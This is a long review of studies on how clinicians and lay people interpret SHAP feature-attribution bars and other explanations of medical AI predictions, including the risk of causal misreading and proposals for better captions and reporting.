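Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, showed people the same 100 invented pairs of values, with a correlation of 0.6, as a bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot or a short text. The bar chart had two bars, one for the average of each half of the data. Only the labels changed between topics, so the same bars could show that students who often eat breakfast have better grades, or that murder rates are higher when more people use Internet Explorer.

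Each of the 136 participants saw all four formats, each with a different topic. They wrote down their conclusions, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a causal statement, for example that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often.

| Format | Agreement with the causal statement | Trials with a causal conclusion in the participant's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 76.6 | 33.8% |
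| Text | 71.3 | 39.0% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% |

Participants drew their own causal conclusions from about a third of the bar charts, but they mostly agreed with a causal statement when the researchers supplied one. Readers may therefore accept a causal caption they would not have written themselves. The plausibility of the causal statement had about ten times the effect of the choice of chart, by the researchers' measure of effect size.

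In a further experiment with 129 people, Xiong and colleagues replaced the topics with the labels X and Y, sorted the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups, and drew the group averages as bars, lines or dots. The average causal rating was 84.8 with two groups, 83.0 with eight and 63.7 with sixteen. Bars received slightly lower ratings (74.3) than lines (77.8) or dots (79.4), so the bar shape does not seem to create the impression of a cause. Condensing many cases into a few numbers seems to matter more.

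That conclusion needs some caution, because with bars alone the causal rating did not rise steadily as the chart became more condensed. It was 72.8 for two groups and highest, at 89.4, for eight. Agreement that X and Y were correlated fell from 92 with two groups to 70 with sixteen, so some readers of the sixteen-group charts may have given lower causal ratings because the relation looked weaker, not because they were more careful about causes.

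A feature-weight chart is even more condensed, showing one number per feature and no individual patients. If condensing data encourages causal readings, these charts should encourage them too. But that is an extrapolation, because Xiong's bars compare the averages of two groups of people, while a feature-weight bar is part of one patient's score.

In the written answers, everyone who drew a causal conclusion treated the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause and the one on the vertical axis as the effect. A reader with a similar habit would take the features in a diagnostic chart as causes of the score. The features do cause the software's score, so the reader is mistaken only if they treat the score as the illness itself.

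*Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) mentions a separate study with a similar result, in which people viewing simple bar charts and line graphs assigned causal effects to the variable that divided the data into groups. It adds that avoiding certain chart types will not solve the problem, because Xiong and colleagues found the illusion in all of them.

Readers also bring their own beliefs about causes. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) reports online studies that asked people about pairs of concepts, one without charts and another with them. People had assumptions about what causes what before they saw any data, and how causal a charted association looked depended on both those assumptions and the association itself. Someone who already believes that obesity causes diabetes may therefore see a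 long obesity bar as confirmation. The belief is correct, but the bar is not evidence for it, and the same reader may accept a confounded bar just as readily if it fits her expectations.

### Explanations that change people's advice

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested more directly whether people mistake what affects the software's output for what causes things in the world. They used counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

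Participants had to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from one, such as renting a penthouse, and others seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. The 93 participants were divided at random into three groups:

- The control group heard nothing about AI.
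- The prediction group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom.
- The explanation group also read a sentence about each factor, such as one stating that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Every participant answered three questions about each factor: whether employees with that factor would also have higher salaries, how confident the participant was in that answer, and whether Tom should acquire that factor in the hope of raising his salary. The first question concerns prediction, and the last concerns causes.

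The explanation group recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), but did not consider them better predictors of salary than the prediction group did (p = 0.36). The explanations changed what people thought would work for Tom without changing what they thought goes together with a high salary, which means people mistook causes of the output for causes of the outcome.

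The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation, and Tešić and Hahn acknowledge that the experiment had too few participants for an effect of that size. It did not appear for education or for working in the private or public sector, which people already regarded as causes. The effect appeared again in a second, larger experiment with 271 participants. There, people who saw only the prediction also recommended the factors more strongly than the control group did (p = 0.02), so hearing that an AI system uses a factor may be enough to make it look like a cause.

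In the second experiment, half of each group also read a note about correlation and causation. The explanation group's note said that the system and its explanations reflect correlations and do not show what causes a higher salary. The note lowered that group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

These explanations were sentences. Bars might have a weaker effect, because they don't lead the reader to imagine changing Tom, as a sentence beginning "If Tom had" does. They might also have a stronger effect, because the sentence is explicitly about what the AI system would have predicted, while a bar labelled "glucose +14.0" isn't limited to the software unless the designer adds that limit.

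Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as strong in unfamiliar subjects as in a familiar one like salary, because the explanations consistently raised recommendations for factors that participants thought were only weakly related to salary. If they are right, bars for laboratory values that a patient has never heard of may be especially likely to mislead him.

### Would clinicians make the same mistake?

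Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Tešić and Hahn tested clinicians or feature-weight charts. Their results may not apply to doctors, who routinely diagnose diseases from signs that do not cause them. A doctor who lowers a patient's fever does not believe she has cured the infection, and seeing a long bar for fever is unlikely to change her mind.

Interviews with cardiovascular healthcare professionals give this view some support. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one clinician said they would have expected NT-proBNP to be the most relevant feature. NT-proBNP is a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain, so it is a sign of heart trouble and not a cause. The clinician rightly called it relevant and did not suggest that removing it from the blood would help. Education may also protect readers a little, since Xiong's better-educated participants gave slightly lower causal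 ratings.

The distinction is easy for fever because everyone knows that the illness causes the fever. It is harder for diet, body weight or an earlier prescription, which could be causes, effects or neither. Trained readers have also made this mistake, as in the earlier examples of smoking and COVID-19 and of eligibility rules for cancer trials, but these examples do not show how common it is.

The wording of research papers can encourage readers to take the bars for causes. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* uses SHAP to explain predictions of whether diabetes will go into remission after weight-loss surgery. "Determinants" suggests causes, and the paper applies the word to eating frequency and snacking because of their SHAP bars. Elsewhere it warns that the rankings are specific to the model and should only suggest hypotheses.

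Five clinicians from one institution rated these SHAP explanations and generally found them understandable and potentially helpful for planning care after surgery. The ratings do not show what kind of planning the clinicians had in mind. Seeing high-risk patients more often requires only a good prediction, but telling a patient to snack less so that the diabetes goes away assumes that snacking is a cause.

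Clinicians also tend to judge a chart by whether it matches their experience. In the cardiovascular interviews, many participants felt that the SHAP bars did, and they liked the quick overview the bars and colours gave them. Several found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." After a brief explanation, most called the chart intuitive.

Comparing the bars with experience will expose a surprising error, such as asthma appearing to protect pneumonia patients, but not a confounded bar that looks plausible. Lee and Freitas (2022) found that healthcare professionals generally welcomed explanations as a way to support safety and trust, but that the explanations had negative effects associated with confirmation bias for a significant set of participants. If a model and a doctor have both learned from patients treated in the same way, their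 agreement adds little evidence, though it may make the doctor more confident.

A direct test would show clinicians either a score alone or a score with bars, then ask how changing each feature would affect the patient's disease. The experiments on diagnosis described next measured other things, mainly accuracy, trust and satisfaction, so they cannot show how often clinicians mistake bars for causes.

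### Strep throat: bars for four signs

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, tested feature bars with 121 American clinicians who treat patients remotely (48 physicians, 13 nurse practitioners and 60 physician assistants). Strep throat is a bacterial infection that doctors treat with antibiotics, which do not help against the more common viral sore throats. A swab test normally distinguishes the two, but a doctor on a video call cannot swab the patient's throat.

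Each clinician assessed eight patients from a description of their symptoms and a photograph of the throat. For the first four, the screen showed the modified Centor score, which adds up points for age, pus on the tonsils, swollen and tender lymph nodes in the neck, a history of fever and the absence of a cough. For the other four, it showed an AI diagnosis of "positive" or "negative" with one of three kinds of supporting information, chosen at random for each clinician:

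- figures on the AI's overall performance, such as its sensitivity and specificity (39 clinicians)
- bars for the contributions of four signs, namely a strawberry-like tongue, redness, pus and enlarged tonsils (39 clinicians)
- photographs of similar patients with the same diagnosis, and of others with the opposite one (43 clinicians)

The table gives the averages. Sensitivity is the share of patients with strep throat whom the clinicians identified, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom they called negative.

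| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with bars | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Share of negative patients referred for a test | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

Sensitivity was six times as high with the bars as with the Centor score. The fall in specificity from 0.75 to 0.65 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the rise in test referrals was (p < 0.001). At these rates, if 20 of 100 patients with a sore throat have strep, clinicians using the Centor score would find 2 of the 20, wrongly diagnose strep in 20 of the other 80, and send 24 of those 80 for a test. With the bars, they would find 12 of the 20, wrongly diagnose strep in 28 of the other 80,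 and send 41 of those 80 for a test.

The experiment cannot show whether the bars contributed to the improvement in sensitivity, because no group received the AI diagnosis without supporting information. Sensitivity was almost the same with all three kinds of information, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the diagnosis. Specificity was significantly lower with bars than with similar cases (p = 0.001), and so was agreement with the AI (63% of cases against 76%).

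The comparison with the Centor score is also uneven, because the AI gave a plain "positive" or "negative" while the score came with a probability of strep throat. That probability was 11–17% for the patients who had strep throat and 5–10% for those who did not. A clinician who took these numbers literally would call every patient negative and have a sensitivity of zero.

The low percentages cannot explain everything, because with the Centor score clinicians diagnosed strep throat in 25% of the patients without it and only 10% of those with it. They were right about 42% of cases, which is worse than chance. Gomez and colleagues had deliberately included patients whose throats looked misleading, and those in this half of the study may have been particularly hard to judge. The AI half always came second and used different patients, so easier cases may account for some of the gain. Each half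 included only two patients with strep throat and two without.

The AI was a mock-up whose diagnoses the researchers set by hand. The diagnoses were always correct, but the clinicians did not know that. Anyone who followed every diagnosis would have had a sensitivity and specificity of 1, and the clinicians with bars fell far short of both. A real system would sometimes be wrong, and the experiment does not show whether the bars would have helped clinicians notice the errors.

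Trust was lower with the bars than with the Centor score (p = 0.02), although clinicians followed the AI more often. Gomez and colleagues attribute the difference partly to clinicians' familiarity with the Centor score, which professional organisations endorse. Lower trust may also explain the extra test referrals. Referring an individual patient is cautious, but it defeats much of the purpose of a remote consultation.

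All four signs in the chart are effects of the infection. The clinicians could recommend supportive care, antibiotics or a test, and none of these choices would show whether they had mistaken a sign for a cause.

### MediBot: a diagnosis that changes

Patients may need an explanation most when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, studied that situation with a fictional diagnostic chatbot called MediBot. In their second experiment, 113 students played a patient with abdominal pain, cramps, bloating, diarrhoea, fatigue and joint pain.

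The story covered six simulated weeks and took 15 to 20 minutes. The patient had recently been exposed to natural water, so MediBot first suspected giardiasis, a parasitic infection. When the test was negative, it changed the diagnosis to irritable bowel syndrome and recommended a diet. The patient's condition went up and down for a few weeks, and further tests showed coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten.

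The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. One group received no explanation, and the other three received a written rationale for each decision, either alone, with charts, or with examples of earlier patients. After each week, students rated MediBot on satisfaction, trust, accuracy, sufficiency, usefulness and completeness.

The groups hardly differed at the start and did not differ at all once the diagnosis was settled. In weeks 3 and 4, while the diagnosis was in doubt, the groups with charts or examples gave higher ratings for satisfaction, accuracy, sufficiency and completeness than the groups with only a written rationale or no explanation. They also trusted MediBot more than the group with no explanation did. Charts and examples did about equally well, and the written rationale alone did no better than no explanation.

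Alam and Mueller compare their symptom bars to LIME's, but theirs showed the probability of each disease given one symptom, which is a different quantity. In the diabetes test, such a bar for a breakfast of 100 would show 15%, because 15% of people have diabetes whatever they ate. A symptom unrelated to a disease therefore gets a bar as high as the disease's overall frequency, whereas a reader would expect a SHAP chart to show no bar for an unrelated feature that the classifier doesn't use.

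The group with charts also saw a second chart, which showed the overall probability of each candidate disease. In an earlier experiment with 80 students, Alam and Mueller used only this kind of chart, along with text, and it also raised ratings around the time of the re-diagnosis. The symptom bars may therefore have added little or nothing.

Students who saw charts judged MediBot more accurate even while it was still treating them for the wrong disease, so higher ratings don't show that the diagnosis was better. Keeping patients from giving up on MediBot could be useful, because its early diagnoses were reasonable given the information it had. But a chart might also keep patients using a bad system, and Alam and Mueller warn against treating satisfaction and trust as signs of accuracy.

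The first experiment asked about understanding only by having students rate statements, such as that they understood why MediBot had changed its mind. Neither experiment tested whether students could say what the bars meant or whether they mistook a symptom for a cause of the disease. The participants were also young and not ill, so real patients might react differently.

### Blood products before surgery

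*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before operations. They made this decision for invented patients, before and after seeing advice from a decision-support system. The task was therefore a treatment decision, not a diagnosis. The clinicians used three versions of the system in varying order, with six patients each. One version gave only the result, another added bars computed with SHAP, and the third added a clinical explanation to the bars.

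The researchers measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is 0 if a clinician keeps the original decision and 1 if the final decision matches the system's advice. They measured usability with a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored out of 100.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, everyone | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 |
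| Weight of advice, emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Usability | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Confidence in using the system (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.30 | 3.49 |

Average acceptance rose about as much when the system added bars as when it then added the clinical explanation. Clinicians gave all three versions nearly identical ratings for unnecessary complexity. In emergency departments, acceptance almost doubled from the first version to the third, while in surgical departments the changes were not significant, although these subgroups are small.

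The clinical explanation always appeared together with the bars, so the comparison cannot show whether text alone would have worked as well. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) gives a reason to suspect that text matters. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures how the output changes when one feature is removed, and presented both as charts and as text to members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP and trusted it more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text.

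The two methods can give very different numbers. In the fever-and-rash model that needs both symptoms, removing either one lowers the patient's probability by 0.8, while SHAP gives each a bar of +0.4. An explanation's format may therefore influence readers more than whether it answers their question.

Acceptance has the same weakness as satisfaction, because it measures how far clinicians moved towards the advice, not whether the advice was good. Bars that increase acceptance help patients if the system is usually better than the clinician and harm them if it is usually worse. Studies of clinicians' preferences don't show whether the bars help patients either. For example, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* collected the opinions of ten clinicians on SHAP and two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care.

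### Explanations in other formats

The strep throat experiment had no group that received AI advice alone. Several medical imaging studies included such a group, but they used explanations other than feature bars.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports the clearest success. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The improvement did not depend on how experienced they were. Explanations can therefore improve diagnosis beyond what predictions alone achieve, at least for specialists and when the explanations are close to their own way of working.

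Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found no such clear benefit. They asked nine sonographers and one doctor to estimate from ultrasound images how far along each pregnancy was. The model explained its estimates by comparing parts of each image with parts of its training images. Each participant assessed 65 images without help, 65 with the model's predictions and 65 with both predictions and explanations.

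| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions reduced the error by a third. Adding explanations reduced it further, but not significantly (p = 0.6), although confidence rose significantly. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also compared the errors as if different people had taken part in each stage, which generally makes a small improvement harder to detect.

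The effect of explanations varied widely among participants. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would improve, so a hospital could not have used these characteristics to decide who should see the explanations.

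The model was much more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 9.4 days, so relying on it usually helped. Explanations may do more harm when the advice is wrong. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work on choosing antidepressants in which clinicians made worse decisions when they saw explanations for incorrect predictions.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared different explanations in two experiments on skin disease, one with 623 lay people and the other with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

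HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive. They raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones. People also relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

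The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and HospiMedica reports that they did best with the prediction alone. The 76 dermatologists, by contrast, did better with explanations. The two groups had different training and saw different explanations, so the results need not conflict. A specialist may be able to check an explanation against the image, while a general practitioner or a patient may have little to check it against.

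## What should the chart say, and when is it better left out?

Someone could correctly calculate the diabetes patient's breakfast bar as −6.4 and still caption it "Breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes". That caption is false and leaves out the information another analyst would need to reproduce the bars.

### Ten things to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such charts. They don't present it as a standard that the field has agreed on. The table shows the checklist filled in for the diabetes patient.

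| Item | For the diabetes patient | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Classifier with two inputs, log-odds of diabetes, one patient | Comparing bars in log-odds with bars in probability |
| 2. Features and display | Glucose in mg/dL, breakfast in grams, signed bars | Reading two copies of one measurement as two weak factors |
| 3. Baseline | Whole population, average glucose 115 and breakfast 60 | Assuming a comparison with healthy people |
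| 4. Filling in unknown features | From the whole population (marginal) | Taking −6.4 and −2.8 for contradictory results |
| 5. Orders or samples | All orders, exact formula | Mistaking a sampling shortcut for the full calculation |
| 6. Guaranteed properties | Bars add up, and an unused feature gets zero | Relying on a property that the method lacks |
| 7. Approximation and chance | No approximation, but coefficients vary with the training data | Ranking two features that differ only by chance |
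| 8. Sanity check | Bars change if someone scrambles the coefficients | Trusting bars that do not depend on what the model learned |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Entering the average breakfast raises the score by exactly 6.4 | Trusting a plausible chart that misdescribes the model |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Glucose and breakfast are correlated (0.5) | Reading more into the bars than the method supports |

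The output scale is easy to overlook. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.494 for the woman's age in predicting whether a cycle of fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. The scale is almost certainly log-odds, because some individual bars for age reach −2.72 and a probability can't fall by more than 1. From the overall live birth rate of 34.6%, a bar of +0.494 raises the probability to about 46%, an increase of 12 percentage points rather than the 49 a reader might assume.

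If two charts of one patient disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output and the same features, then comparing the baselines and the ways of filling in unknown features, and then measuring the approximation error. An analyst should report that the methods disagree only if all of these match.

The checklist can be short. The completed example for a credit-risk model takes one paragraph, which reports no sampling error because Tree SHAP is exact. But the example uses 1,000 reference records, and a different 1,000 would shift the bars slightly. In the diabetes test, the choice of reference patients alone would give the glucose bar a standard deviation of about 0.25 with 1,000 patients and about 0.8 with 100.

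A more serious gap is that no item covers which claim the bars should support. The checklist is partly meant to help readers decide whether an attribution suits their question, and the item on known weaknesses should discourage overinterpretation. But an analyst could complete all ten items for the diabetes chart and still print the false caption underneath. An eleventh item should therefore require the analyst to state whether the bars describe the software's calculation, an association among patients or the effect of a treatment.

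### A new caption for the diabetes patient

For this chart, the claim is about the software's calculation. A better version might look like this:

```
                            lowers the score | raises the score
Glucose 150 (E)                              |██████████████ +14.0 (12.4 to 15.6)
Breakfast 100 (C)  −6.4 (−7.2 to −5.6) ██████|

E = effect of the disease    C = corrects another reading
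```

> The model estimates a 57% probability of diabetes. Given this glucose value, a large breakfast lowers the model's estimate. The bars do not show how changing glucose or breakfast would affect the disease.
>
> *Details: marginal SHAP in log-odds, compared with the average of the whole population (−7.33, which is not the average risk). The intervals cover 95% of classifiers trained on different samples of 5,000 patients.*

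The intervals assume that the hospital fits the classifier by logistic regression. A different 5,000 patients would give slightly different coefficients, and the usual large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the glucose bar and 0.4 for the breakfast bar. The patient's total score varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, because a larger glucose coefficient tends to come with a more negative breakfast coefficient. A model's predictions can therefore be fairly stable even when its bars vary from one sample of patients to another.

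The caption has to state what the analyst repeated to compute the interval. Rerunning the exact formula with new random seeds would give an interval of zero width, because the formula has no random step. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, recommend repeating the SHAP analysis with several random seeds or on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the original patients. They would fail a model whose most influential features change direction or move substantially in rank. To capture the uncertainty in the coefficients, the analyst also has to retrain the model on each bootstrap sample, rather than only recalculate the bars of one fixed model.

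Another useful mark is R, for a record of care. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive care. Its most influential features are gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium. Sedative use would get an R, because it records a doctor's decision and may simply identify the sickest patients. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, might get an E if the *E. coli* infection came first.

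SHAP software cannot assign these marks, because they depend on medical knowledge and on when staff recorded each value. A doubtful feature should get a question mark, since readers might take an unmarked bar for a cause. Breakfast has its own mark for the same reason. A hospital would still have to test whether readers notice and understand the marks.

### Printed warnings and what follows them

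Many clinical papers already warn that SHAP does not show causes. In *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 254 patients with bleeding deep in the brain. Their model predicts which patients will be dead, or unable to walk or look after themselves without help, after three months. They state in the methods section that SHAP "does not infer causality" and give similar warnings in the results and discussion.

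Yet they also write that a higher score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, "played a protective role", and that a fast heart rate, a temperature above 37 °C and a body mass index above 30 "all elevated the risk of poor outcome". Reduced consciousness is usually a sign of how badly the bleeding has affected the brain, so the coma score should get an E. A more accurate sentence would be "The model predicted a lower risk for patients with higher coma scores."

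Luo and colleagues base their recommendations on the total score, not on individual bars. They suggest that if other hospitals confirm the model's accuracy, doctors could monitor high-risk patients more closely and spare low-risk patients a long stay in intensive care. The second suggestion has a danger that a warning about SHAP does not cover. Like the asthma patients with pneumonia, some low-risk patients may have done well because of the observation they received. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that care guided by the model improves outcomes, and they call for prospective trials.

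Fu and colleagues are more consistent. They devote a section to the difference between interpretability and causality, and warn that a feature's high SHAP value is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. They suggest using the bars to counsel patients and to decide which data to collect first. Both uses need only good predictions, and Fu and colleagues repeat the causal warning in their advice on data collection.

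Their "embryo quality" scale runs from 1 to 5 and combines the quality of the embryos with how many the doctors transferred. Level 3 means one high-quality embryo, and level 4 means two embryos, only one of which is high quality. The average SHAP values for these two levels are almost identical, at +0.24 and +0.25. In the methods section, they warn against reading the scale as a grade for each embryo, but in the discussion they write that "each morphological grade improvement" raises the predicted probability. That wording could lead a patient to think that level 4 means a better embryo than level 3.

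Zhang and colleagues warn that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects, but they contradict this warning when they say a model should fail if its key explanations depend mainly on features without a plausible mechanism. A reviewer who demanded a mechanism linking breakfast to diabetes might remove breakfast from the diabetes classifier, unless they accepted that it corrects the glucose reading. Removing it would raise the error rate from 1.5% to 5.0%. Reviewers can ask for a mechanism to find features that need investigation, but they shouldn't delete a feature just because it lacks one.

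A one-sentence warning is worth printing, because a note about correlation weakened people's causal advice in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment. But a general warning does not tell readers which bars are effects of the disease, and it is unlikely to counteract a results section full of words like "protective", so the sentence that describes each bar also has to be correct by itself.

### Keep the chart, because clinicians want it

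The best evidence for this position comes from interviews with 15 cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. They compared three explanations of one prediction that a patient's heart failure would worsen: SHAP bars, a table of what-if scenarios and a short rule based on two laboratory values. Twelve ranked the bars first. Eight praised the quick overview, which matters to busy doctors.

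However, the interviews did not measure decisions, and each participant saw only one example of each explanation. A quick overview may encourage doctors to treat whichever feature has the longest bar. One cardiologist said they would use the bars when choosing medication doses and would investigate problems such as anaemia or iron deficiency. It is reasonable for a bar to prompt a test for anaemia, but choosing a dose requires knowing what the drug will do to the patient, which the bars do not show.

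Supporters can reply that clinicians can recognise this danger. Discussing the what-if table, one participant warned that it might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise haemoglobin, which would be the wrong treatment. Several participants also wanted additions that would make the bars easier to judge, such as normal ranges and changes over time. Eight favoured combining explanations, and one suggested showing the bars by default with the scenarios a click away. The caption above could likewise keep its first paragraph always visible and show the details on request.

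Some of the chart's benefit may not depend on the bars. A list of the patient's values beside their normal ranges would expose many typing errors without suggesting that one value contributed more than another. A hospital that wants to justify the chart should compare it with such a list.

### Use a model whose bars are exact

In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for models that people can understand directly. If a model is a sum of one term per feature, the bars can show those terms without a second method to approximate them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also recommends interpretable models where feasible, although its interviews used SHAP bars for a random forest.

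The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate, which could harm patients. In two of the studies above, the loss was small or undetectable:

| AUC on test patients | Logistic regression | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage, Luo and colleagues | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| Live birth, Fu and colleagues | 0.737 | 0.762 |

The haemorrhage result is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Both confidence intervals run from about 0.68 to 0.91, so the test could have missed a substantial difference.

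The live birth comparison is larger, with 2,332 test cycles. The complex model correctly ranks about 25 more pairs of cycles per 1,000. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers coded categories as numbers, so logistic regression had to treat ten treatment protocols, numbered 0 to 9, as steps on one scale. An additive model with a separate weight for each protocol might do better. Fu and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts correct positive predictions and subtracts a penalty for false ones. The models had almost the same net benefit across the thresholds that matter most in practice.

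The information available to the model mattered more than the algorithm. With only what doctors know before treatment, a complex model reached an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.691 for a logistic regression. Adding information about the embryos and the transfer raised the complex model's AUC to 0.761.

Exact bars can still mislead, as with asthma in the pneumonia model and breakfast in the diabetes classifier. Some are also hard to interpret, because eight of the 14 features in the haemorrhage model are texture measurements from brain scans, with names such as "Wavelet_0363", which a doctor cannot compare with clinical experience. Supporters of additive models can answer that exactness at least lets developers find and change a wrong term, as Caruana and colleagues proposed for asthma. That is a good reason to try an additive model first and measure what a more complex one adds. Zhang and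 colleagues also want interpretable models to remain a benchmark where accuracy is comparable, though they accept explanations of complex models after rigorous stability tests and clinical validation.

### Leave the explanation out and test the model

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) argues that explanations may not give doctors information relevant to their decisions, and that readers struggle not to interpret them causally. Such interpretations can cause harm by strengthening a doctor's existing beliefs without good reason, or by leading the doctor to reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. For example, a doctor might reject the diabetes classifier because breakfast seems to protect against diabetes.

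The paper would base trust on validation, which checks predictions on other patients, and on impact studies, which test whether using the model improves shared decisions between doctors and patients. Validation can reveal problems that a chart of SHAP values does not show, such as worse performance on later data. When Fu and colleagues trained their model on cycles from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on cycles from 2023 and 2024, its AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.762 in a random split. Shorter follow-up of the most recent patients may explain part of the drop.

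The pneumonia model is the hardest case for this position because validation did not reveal the asthma error, and a trial could miss it too. In the earlier hypothetical, the risk of death was 11% without asthma, and with asthma it was 5% in intensive care or 25% at home. Suppose a trial has two groups of 1,000 patients, each including 50 with asthma, and the model changes care only by sending the asthma patients in its group home. About 117 patients would die in the group treated according to the model, compared with 107 in the other group. Chance alone gives the difference between two such groups a standard deviation of about 14 deaths, so the trial would probably not detect the ten extra deaths.

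A trial that analysed asthma patients separately would probably detect the difference in their deaths, about 12 or 13 expected against 2 or 3, even if the model were unexplained. But somebody has to think of asthma first, and in the pneumonia project a readable rule drew attention to it. Developers therefore have a strong reason to examine the bars before a trial, ideally with clinicians who know how the hospital treats each group.

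This does not mean the hospital must show the bars to every doctor and patient. During a consultation, the chart is better left out if its main bars change order when developers retrain the model, or if the reader cannot tell what the features mean. It is also the wrong chart for a patient who asks what to change.
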